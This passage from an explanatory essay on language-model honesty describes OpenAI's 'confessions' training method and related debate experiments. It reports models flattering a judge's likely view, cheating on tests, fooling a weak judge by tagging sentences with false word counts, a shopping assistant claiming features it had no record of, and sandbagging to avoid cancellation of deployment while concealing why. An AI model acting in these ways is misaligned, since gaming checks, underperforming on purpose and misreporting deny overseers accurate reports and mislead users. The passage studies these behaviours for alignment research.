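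The order in which debaters speak is unrelated to truth, but it can sway a judge. When the debaters took turns, so that the second could always read the first's latest argument, the judge usually favoured the second. When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model's view, the model often chose to argue for the judge's side. The actual judge was told to be objective and did not play the person described, so the experiment doesn't show whether this tactic wins debates. If it does, training models on such verdicts would reward sycophancy again.

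### Rewarding admissions separately

The argument's fifth premise is that a model loses approval if it admits a fault but not if the fault stays hidden. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to change this. After replying to the user, the model must produce a second output, called a confession, that lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the original answer.

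A model can be trained so that if it cheats, it keeps the reward for cheating and can earn more by admitting it. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. That total includes responses where it had nothing to confess. If it misbehaved in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess to about 22% of its violations.

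The reward model that scores confessions has no correct answers to check them against, so a model could learn to deceive it too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect honesty to get more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating gets more reward on average. Denying the cheating in the confession might also fool the reward model 50% of the time, but cheating is easy to confirm once the model has pointed it out. If the reward model accepts truthful admissions more than 50% of the time, confessing gets more reward on average than lying.

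In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of a different length, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest as training continued, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

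Anyone can confirm a wrong word count by recounting, but a misleading choice of evidence is much harder to confirm. The judge might therefore be no more likely to accept an honest admission than a denial, which would remove the incentive to confess.

Confessions also depend on whether the model recognises its mistakes. OpenAI found that most unconfessed failures happened because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that treats its own convincing error as correct won't report it. The method is better suited to cases like the shopping assistant that claimed features it had no record of, because that model had the information it needed to admit the problem.

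A confession doesn't stop the misbehaviour, and an answer produced by cheating still earns its reward. If a developer used confessions to lower that reward, training would again discourage the model from admitting faults. Developers can use confessions to find faults in their training tasks or to monitor a model in use, but confessions don't protect a user who sees only the original answer.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues reported that, in most tests, a newer version of the training made the model much more likely to admit misbehaviour. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model could keep deployment from being cancelled by scoring below 50%. It often admitted submitting wrong answers but left out the reason. The researchers proposed adding confessions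 to all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which is possible because the method needs no answer key, but they had not yet tested it on that scale.
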